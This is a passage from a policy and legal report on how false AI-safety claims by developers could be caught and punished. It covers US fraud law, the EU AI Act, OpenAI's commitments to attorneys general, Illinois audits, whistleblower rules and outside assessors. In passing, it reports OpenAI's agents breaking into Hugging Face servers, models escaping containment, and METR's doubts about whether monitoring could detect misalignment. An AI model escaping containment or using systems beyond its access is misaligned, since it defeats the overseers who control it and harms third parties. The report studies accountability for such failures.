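In the Massey case, a West Virginia court reached the opposite conclusion, although "job one every day" is no more specific than BP's "number one priority" and the two rulings came only a month apart. The court thought that the truth of Massey's claims could be determined, and that Massey had made them important to investors by linking safety to profit. Massey also claimed to be a "recognized industry leader in safety", which is easier to test than BP's wish to become a world leader, because it describes the present and compares Massey with other companies.

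The Ninth Circuit was also fairly generous to investors in a 2014 case about BP's oil spills in Alaska. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* reports that the court allowed a claim over BP's "environmental best practices", but not over the chief executive's praise for "world class" leak detection. The two phrases seem about equally precise. The court also allowed a claim over management's stated belief that BP complied with environmental law, though it has since adopted a stricter test for statements of belief.

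BP's sentence about following procedures is the opposite kind of exception. It describes a present practice that an inspector could check, but Ellison listed it with the vague statements and did not explain why. A general boast may therefore still expose a developer to a claim, and a court may dismiss a claim based on a factual sentence. The plaintiff's best protection is an internal company document that directly contradicts the sentence, as Brown's presentations did at SolarWinds.

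### When mines had to show investors their safety records

Three months after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, Congress required companies that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, including serious citations, proposed fines and deaths. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published this information on its website, so the law mainly brought it to a new audience.

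In a 2017 study, *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC to mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labor productivity also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some output for safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the fall in injuries as a sign that companies reduce risks when their failures become visible.

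The comparison accounts for changes that affected all mines equally, but other changes after the explosion may have affected some mines more than others. For instance, inspectors and journalists may have paid more attention to large listed companies. Mines also report their own injuries, and a company can make that number look better, as Massey did. The fall in citations is stronger evidence because inspectors write them.

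If the result is right, Massey's truth-on-the-market defense rested on a doubtful assumption, because facts on a government website seem not to have had their full effect until companies had to report them to investors. A court could therefore reasonably ask who had noticed a public fact before accepting that it corrected a false statement. An AI developer that advertised secure testing could not rely too heavily on having disclosed its failures on page 150 of a system card.

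A similar rule for AI developers would be harder to design, because no agency inspects their test environments or counts their failures in a standard way. California's incident reports are confidential, so investors could not use them to compare developers.

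## Statements and undertakings made to governments

Developers make some statements about safety only to officials. A company may brief federal testers before it releases a model, or send the European Commission a report that its customers never see. Consumer and securities law can do little about a falsehood in such a document, because nobody relied on it to buy anything. Other laws prohibit false statements to governments, and one of them allows for imprisonment.

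### The federal crime of making a false statement

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes lies to the US government, even if the speaker took no oath. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Introduction to False Statements Instructions*, a guide for trial judges, the law covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully":

1. conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device"
2. makes a materially false statement
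3. uses a document that he knows contains one

The matter must also fall within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch. An individual usually faces up to five years in prison. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 or twice what the company gained or others lost, whichever is greater.

Prosecutors generally accept that "willfully" in section 1001 means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful, so an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not a crime under that section. If a developer's log wrongly shows that its safety committee reviewed every model, an employee who trusts the log and repeats the claim to a federal agency has not broken the law in section 1001.

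The federal law against false statements once covered only statements to departments and agencies. Congress substantially revised it in 1996, according to *Modern Federal Jury Instructions-Criminal* (2022). It now also covers statements to Congress, but only in administrative matters and in formal investigations or reviews, so it probably doesn't apply to an executive who misleads a senator in a private conversation.

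### What developers tell federal testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release. CSIS notes that these agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for sharing unreleased models that the White House set up by executive order in June 2026. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the law.

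An AI developer that voluntarily takes part in CAISI's evaluations and lies to the agency probably violates the federal false-statements statute. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had voluntarily called the FBI and said that his wife had been kidnapped, when she had in fact left him. The Supreme Court held that the matter was within the FBI's jurisdiction because investigating kidnappings is part of its job, and evaluating AI models is just as clearly part of CAISI's.

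Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model and writes that it is the version customers will get, when the release version is much better at hacking. If the employee who wrote this knew it was false, the main dispute would be about materiality. A false statement is material under section 1001 if it could influence a decision of the body that received it. The developer would argue that CAISI had no decision to influence because it cannot block a release. A court would probably reject this argument, since CAISI decides what to test and what to tell other agencies, and the government sometimes restricts powerful models. On June 12, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

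A developer has more freedom to stay silent than to make false statements. In 2008, a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had left out facts when he asked for ethics advice. He had sought the advice voluntarily, and no law required him to tell the ethics officers everything. A developer that never mentions a worrying test result to CAISI has probably committed no crime, unless it took active steps to hide the result. Many courts also acquit a speaker whose words were literally true, so a half-truth is safer here than under consumer-protection law. OpenAI (2026) has asked Congress to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models. If Congress did so and listed the required disclosures, omitting one could become a crime.

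Promises to the government are harder to punish than false descriptions. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a promise to an agency can violate section 1001 if the speaker never meant to keep it. That could apply to the commitments six companies signed after meeting President Trump in September 2026, but only if someone signed in bad faith, not if a company later changed its mind.

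These arguments are weaker in federal investigations. On October 14, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. Section 1001 clearly covers a knowingly false answer to such a demand.

Only federal prosecutors can bring these cases, and individuals can be difficult to convict. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. It agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million on a related charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year.

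### False claims for federal money

Developers also sell to the government, which brings them under the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, or a false statement material to such a claim, owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes recklessness, so the government has less to prove than under section 1001. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

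Suppose an agency pays $50 million for a model because the developer says it keeps the agency's data on isolated servers. The statement is false, and a court finds that the service was worth only $40 million. The agency's loss of $10 million is tripled, so the developer owes $30 million before penalties.

Materiality is often the hardest element to prove. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) arose after a teenager died following treatment at a Massachusetts clinic that used unqualified staff and billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for their work. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it describes a service but omits that the supplier broke an important rule in providing it. But the Court called the materiality standard "demanding". If the government pays despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation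 did not matter to it.

This law can apply when a contractor misdescribes its safeguards, as the case of MorseCorp, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, shows. In 2021, MorseCorp told the Defense Department that it had scored 104 for cybersecurity, on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year, a consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. MorseCorp did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025, it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which began with a whistleblower's lawsuit.

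A frontier developer could make the same mistake with a score for resistance to misuse, if a contract asked for one. But a safety framework on a website usually isn't part of a government contract, and an agency that kept buying ChatGPT after the Hugging Face break-in would struggle to argue that OpenAI's containment of test models was material to its payments. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, so damages of three times the price would be only $3. The Pentagon contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won that summer, worth up to $200 million each, carry much more potential liability.

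### Making an executive sign

In a large company, the person who makes a false statement often doesn't know the facts, even though other employees do. Congress addressed this problem in financial reporting with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and must certify that they have evaluated the company's procedures for getting important information to them. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

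Anthropic's executives must now sign these certifications. One part of the law covers any untrue statement of a material fact in the report, so it applies to what Anthropic tells investors there about escaped models. It doesn't cover a system card or a safety framework published elsewhere.

A June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required AI developers to submit a yearly certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury", signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Amendments that August removed the perjury clause. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed still required a signed yearly statement, but it was enforceable only through civil penalties. SB 53 requires no personal certification.

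Unlike SB 53, the June draft also required a developer to write its safety protocol in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Without such a rule, a certification may achieve little, because an executive can safely swear that her company used outside testers "as appropriate". A more detailed protocol would give her good reason to ask her staff for proof before signing.

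Even a clear certification does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy because it believed, or at least could not rule out, that he had not known about the fraud. Certifications are probably more valuable for their effect on what executives do before they sign.

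### What developers must tell the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state.

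The Act says little about how to do this. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills in the detail for companies that sign it. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of adopting it. It must also submit a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report must include:

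- why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what safety margin it has left
- the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- how it tested the model and what it found
- any reports by independent outside evaluators

The second item should make false assurances easier to identify. If a developer tells the AI Office that its case for release depends on the model being unable to work alone for more than a day, but its own tests show the model working alone for three days, the developer can't easily claim it was only giving an opinion.

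The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. If a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

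The same maximum applies to supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This provision is broader than section 1001 because it covers negligent errors and incomplete answers, but it seems to be meant for answers to the Commission's formal requests. A company that put a falsehood in a model report submitted under the code could argue that nobody had requested the information. The Commission could respond that the underlying failure broke the Act anyway, or formally request the same information and see whether the company repeated the falsehood.

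### One false statement in Europe and in California

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue says an outside laboratory tested its new model for two weeks, when the laboratory had only three days. The developer makes the claim once on its website, where SB 53 applies, and once in response to a formal request from the AI Office.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation | $600 million | $1 million |
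| Share of annual revenue | 3% | 0.005% |
| When a mistake is excused | If the company was not negligent | If the statement was made in good faith and reasonable |
| Who acts | The European Commission | The California Attorney General |
| Power to order changes to a model | Yes | None in the penalty section |

The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of the developer's revenue. California would need to prove 600 separate violations to reach that amount. The EU calculates its maximum from worldwide revenue, so it would be the same even if the developer earned only a twentieth of its revenue in Europe.

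The actual gap would probably be smaller, because the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate to the violation's seriousness and duration, and an overstated testing period would hardly justify the maximum. The EU's courts can also reduce a fine. But even a fine of one-tenth of the maximum would be 60 times what California could seek under SB 53 for the statement on the website.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

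A government can also bargain for commitments when a company needs something from it. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its original nonprofit would control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to block the change. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

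Both officials agreed that October not to object, on conditions. Unlike a promise on a web page, these conditions were part of an exchange, because OpenAI got its restructuring. The main safety terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are as follows:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
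- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety.
- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
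- OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

Delaware obtained much the same terms. They mostly specify who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider. They don't require any particular test or safeguard, so OpenAI could weaken its Preparedness Framework without breaking the agreement, provided that the people authorized to make the change approved it and considered only what the terms allow.

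### How California could enforce its agreement

Either OpenAI or California's Attorney General can take a dispute over their agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The agreement has no penalty clause, so the Attorney General would ask for a court order, for example one requiring OpenAI to restore the committee's right of approval. He also has separate powers over charities under state law. Delaware named no court or penalty when it announced its terms.

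California's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having given the state accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had concealed something important, the state could argue that it was free to object after all. But a judge would now be very reluctant to undo a restructuring that investors have relied on for a year.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission is the most ambitious term and probably the hardest to enforce. If the directors approved an early release and OpenAI's revenue rose, the state would need evidence of their reasons to prove a breach, such as minutes that discuss a competitor's sales. A director could also say that revenue pays for safety research and so serves the mission. The rule binds directors, and many safety decisions never reach them. For example, on-call staff let the evaluation continue before the Hugging Face break-in.

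The committee's powers are easier to check, and it has used them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticized the restructuring, counts this as compliance but notes that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted.

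The coalition reviewed OpenAI's commitments one by one in September 2026. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. These incidents are weak evidence of a breach, since directors who think only of the mission can still oversee a company that makes serious mistakes. Three of the review's five signatories work for LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the break-in later that month.

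The coalition has a stronger point about resources. It found no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. The agreement requires the company to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. But if the board never asks for them, the company has arguably broken no promise, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. When the agreement was new, KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent.

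OpenAI had a year to add a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it met that deadline on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. This was exactly what the agreement required. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

### Whether either state has invoked its agreement

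Neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking these commitments. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's adherence to them was protecting the nonprofit's independence. He has announced no finding. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

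California Attorney General Bonta filed his November lawsuit in the court that the agreement names for disputes, and the defendants include the nonprofit as well as the company. But he sued under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which fit the case better because the state doesn't have to show what OpenAI's directors were thinking. California kept its rights under the agreement, which reserves both sides' positions in other litigation. The state could still use the agreement if evidence from the lawsuit showed, for instance, that OpenAI's managers had kept the warning signs of May and June from the Safety and Security Committee.

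## How a false statement would be discovered: audits, whistleblowers and outside assessors

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents on its own servers, which gave California's Attorney General something to investigate. A false claim about safety usually leaves no such evidence. If a developer writes that a committee reviews every model before anyone uses it internally, only the company's staff know whether the committee met. A missed meeting harms nobody who might complain, and no incident report would mention it. Someone who can see the company's records, such as an auditor, an employee or an outside researcher to whom the company has given access, has to compare them with what it told the public.

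### What an Illinois auditor has to check

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of SB 315, which contains the framework duty, the reports at each release, and the ban on false or misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so as the law is worded, an auditor need not look for incidents that the company failed to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's requirements in general.

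Section 10 includes the ban on false statements, so the auditor must consider whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk and its framework were accurate. Neither California nor New York gives any outsider that task.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good, so a developer could set a capability threshold that no model will reach for years, follow its framework, and pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, expects audits to verify that safeguards work. The text of SB 315 requires this only if the framework itself promises effective safeguards. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority to ensure it.

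Suppose again that a developer's safety committee reviewed 39 of 40 models, and that its log wrongly lists all 40. An auditor who reads only the log will find nothing wrong. One who picks ten models at random and asks for the minutes of their reviews has a 25% chance of picking the unreviewed model, and one who starts with the most capable models will find it immediately. If the committee had instead approved every model in five minutes, the auditor might have to accept that it followed the rule, and could criticize the quick approvals only in the part of the report on internal controls.

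An audit would also help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor would have to decide what the framework required. The auditor's interpretation would not bind a court and might come a year after the release, but it would be the first from someone who had seen the company's records and was neither an employee nor a critic of the company.

### Who chooses the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because traditional auditors may not know enough about AI, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

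An auditor with no stake in the developer still has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again next year. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for services other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and created a board to inspect their work. SB 315 does not expressly ban consulting by AI auditors, and it creates no body to inspect them.

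### What the public and the state would see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask to see the report itself, but the developer may still redact it, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may therefore see no more than the public does at first. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could demand it in a lawsuit.

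The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Without notes, an auditor could struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This is the main benefit of audits for anyone trying to hold a developer to its word. An adverse report would also make the good-faith exception much harder to use, since a company that has read it can't reasonably keep making a claim its own auditor found false. A favorable report would help the company show that its claim was reasonable.

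*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory, so they can fix any problems. A developer that ran the trial through its lawyers might be able to keep the findings confidential. But legal privilege protects what the company tells its lawyers, not the underlying facts, so prosecutors or plaintiffs could still question the engineers.

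### Why California and New York have no audits

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Earlier audit requirements in other states had not become law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the September amendments that added the good-faith exception removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act also included a yearly audit when it was introduced in 2025, but legislators removed the audit before passing the bill that June.

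Audits were "contentious among some industry groups" in Illinois too, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. Opponents had a practical argument, because there was no agreed method for auditing a frontier developer and hardly anyone was qualified to do it. But California's draft had allowed more than four years to solve those problems, so the cost of audits and companies' reluctance to open their records probably also mattered.

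California began preparing for AI audits in September 2026. SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organization, for example for a conflict of interest or a material misrepresentation in an audit report. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reported that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Illinois duty starts on the same day as California's deadline, so California may end up vetting auditors whose main work is checking compliance with Illinois law.

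### California's AB 1

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. Her office's announcement, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), notes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies' voluntary reports. Ziosi and others had concluded in the Carnegie report a month earlier that California needed to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

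The bill would apply its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, instead of those with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would cover well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. It would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents like those of the summer of 2026 within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including ones to disclose information about an incident or to suspend a model's training, use or release.

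State assignment would remove the auditor's incentive to please the company that pays it, but evaluators who spend years in one company could still come to see things its way. In a possible example from banking, Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had stationed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She alleged that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. An AI evaluator would face much the same question of whether a company really has the policy it claims to have.

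A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and serving customers, with independent verification, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Such reports could have exposed OpenAI's shortfall on its 20 percent pledge within weeks.

Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor of both bills, and Mowshowitz, who supports them, expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form once its authors fix technical problems. But neither bill has had a hearing. The session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and a new governor will decide whether to sign what the Legislature passes. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers "are still learning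 about the pitfalls" of compulsory audits.

### Whom SB 53 protects

An employee may notice a false statement the day the company publishes it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information, or from using a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Falsely claiming to comply with a framework violates SB 53, so an employee who reports such a claim does not also have to show that anyone was in danger.

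SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a press officer who learns that her announcement was false or a salesperson who knowingly sends banks a false security claim. An earlier draft of the bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The final law leaves them out, although developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models and look for weaknesses, and these specialists may know exactly what a test found.

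The law's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, which is how the shortfall in OpenAI's computing pledge became public.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The criticism is largely right for contractors, but it understates the protection employees have under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about a suspected violation of a statute. The press officer could rely on that law if she reported a false statement that violated SB 53. SB 53 adds more protection for the safety researcher who fears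 a catastrophe but can't point to any law the company has broken.

In a retaliation case, once a covered employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which needs clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. California's general whistleblower law sets the same standard for other employees. A covered employee who wins can also recover her lawyers' fees.

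### Complaints that stay inside the company

Large developers must give covered employees a way to complain anonymously within the company. They must update the employee who complained every month on the investigation. Every quarter, they must report complaints to officers and directors, except anyone accused in the complaint.

These complaints may matter in court even if the employee never contacts the state. Suppose a researcher complains in March that a published claim about monitoring is false, the directors hear about the complaint by June, and the company repeats the claim in July. The company would struggle to argue that it repeated the claim in good faith, and an investor could use the complaint as evidence of scienter. The Attorney General would first have to learn that the complaint existed, but a subpoena for every complaint about monitoring is much easier to draft than one for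 every document about monitoring.

Illinois copied most of these rules, including the definition of a covered employee. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that covered employees there may also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of SB 315 violations. New York's frontier AI law has no comparable whistleblower rules, but the state's general law has protected former employees and individual contractors since 2022, so a contractor there may be better protected in this respect than one in California.

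### Rewards, and a bill in Congress

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no money. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects when a whistleblower's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. If the SEC fined a developer $100 million for misleading investors about safety, the whistleblower would receive $10 million to $30 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the same percentages would yield $100,000 to $300,000. A senior AI researcher may have far more than that in company shares, and would risk their value by reporting.

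The SEC's whistleblower program covers false statements to investors, so it would not reward someone who revealed a falsehood that mattered only to the public. An insider who knows of a false claim for government money can sue under the False Claims Act and keep a share of any money recovered.

Securities law also protects some people whom SB 53 leaves out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits retaliation against employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of those companies' contractors. Someone who tests Anthropic's models for an outside firm might therefore have a claim if her employer punished her for reporting that Anthropic had deceived its shareholders, though SB 53 would not protect her.

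Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as violations of federal law, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill offers no rewards for reporting. It is not known to have passed either chamber, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

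### Outsiders whom the developers let in

Developers have begun to give outside researchers more access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

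| | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| What they can look into | Compliance with section 10 of SB 315 | Access similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each |
| Who publishes | The developer must publish the report | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto it | Each assessor, independently |
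| What the company can control | Redactions the law allows | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is accurate about METR's access but not about its power. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change what it does. If METR finds that Anthropic's description of its monitoring is false, METR can only publish the finding and rely on others to act on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

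The rights to redact and delay matter most when a report contradicts the company. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to remove details that would help a hacker, but those details may also be the evidence that a public statement was false. A two-month delay would be harmless for a study of how models reason, but not for a report on a safeguard that OpenAI was describing to customers in the meantime.

The agreed scope of an outside assessment can also exclude the question a court would ask. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, although what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June is central to whether its later statements were misleading. A state attorney general is not bound by that agreement and could subpoena an assessor's records. A promise of confidentiality to the developer would not normally justify refusing.

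### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic judged in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR published a review of that part of the report on October 20, 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

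METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is weak evidence that the risk was low, even though METR had seen more than the public. An auditor can check whether a committee met by reading the minutes, but no comparable record shows whether a model would turn against its developer. An outsider with full access to Anthropic's files would face much the same uncertainty as Anthropic's own staff.

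After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That doesn't show that Anthropic wrote anything false, but SB 53 bans misleading statements too. The law lets developers redact the documents they must publish, but it doesn't excuse a redaction that creates a false impression. A plaintiff would have to show that the public text gave readers a materially better impression of the monitoring than the full text did. Anthropic could answer that it was unlikely to be deceiving people if it showed the examples to an independent critic, and that METR had agreed with its overall conclusion. The Attorney General, who knows about the examples only because of METR's review, could settle the matter by demanding them.

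## How developers can change or narrow what they are held to

Auditors, employees and outside researchers can only compare a developer's conduct with what it has said, and the developer chooses what to say. It can lawfully amend its safety framework, keep its most ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 does not cover, word its promises loosely, or say nothing.

### Amending a framework

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification, but doesn't specify whether the change takes effect before publication. Suppose a framework requires two weeks of external testing before every release. On March 9 the company drops the requirement, on March 10 it releases a model without that testing, and on April 8 it publishes the new framework. The Attorney General could argue that the old rule still applied on March 10, because it was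 the only one the public could read. The company would answer that the 30 days are pointless unless it can act on a change before publishing it.

The Attorney General's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the company may have a problem under either reading. It also had to publish a report by March 10 summarizing the steps it took to fulfill its framework. If the company claimed in that report to have followed the framework but didn't mention the amendment, the claim would probably be misleading, because readers would have compared it with the old text.

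The Attorney General could also sue over a false justification. For example, a company might write that it dropped a test because the science had changed, while its emails show that it wanted to beat a competitor to market. The company would have satisfied the law if it had honestly written that its competitors don't run the test.

Some companies set stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to publish any change on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself the full 30 days to publish changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. Its legal department oversees amendments, and the board's Safety and Security Committee receives material ones "for oversight", which may not include the right to reject them.

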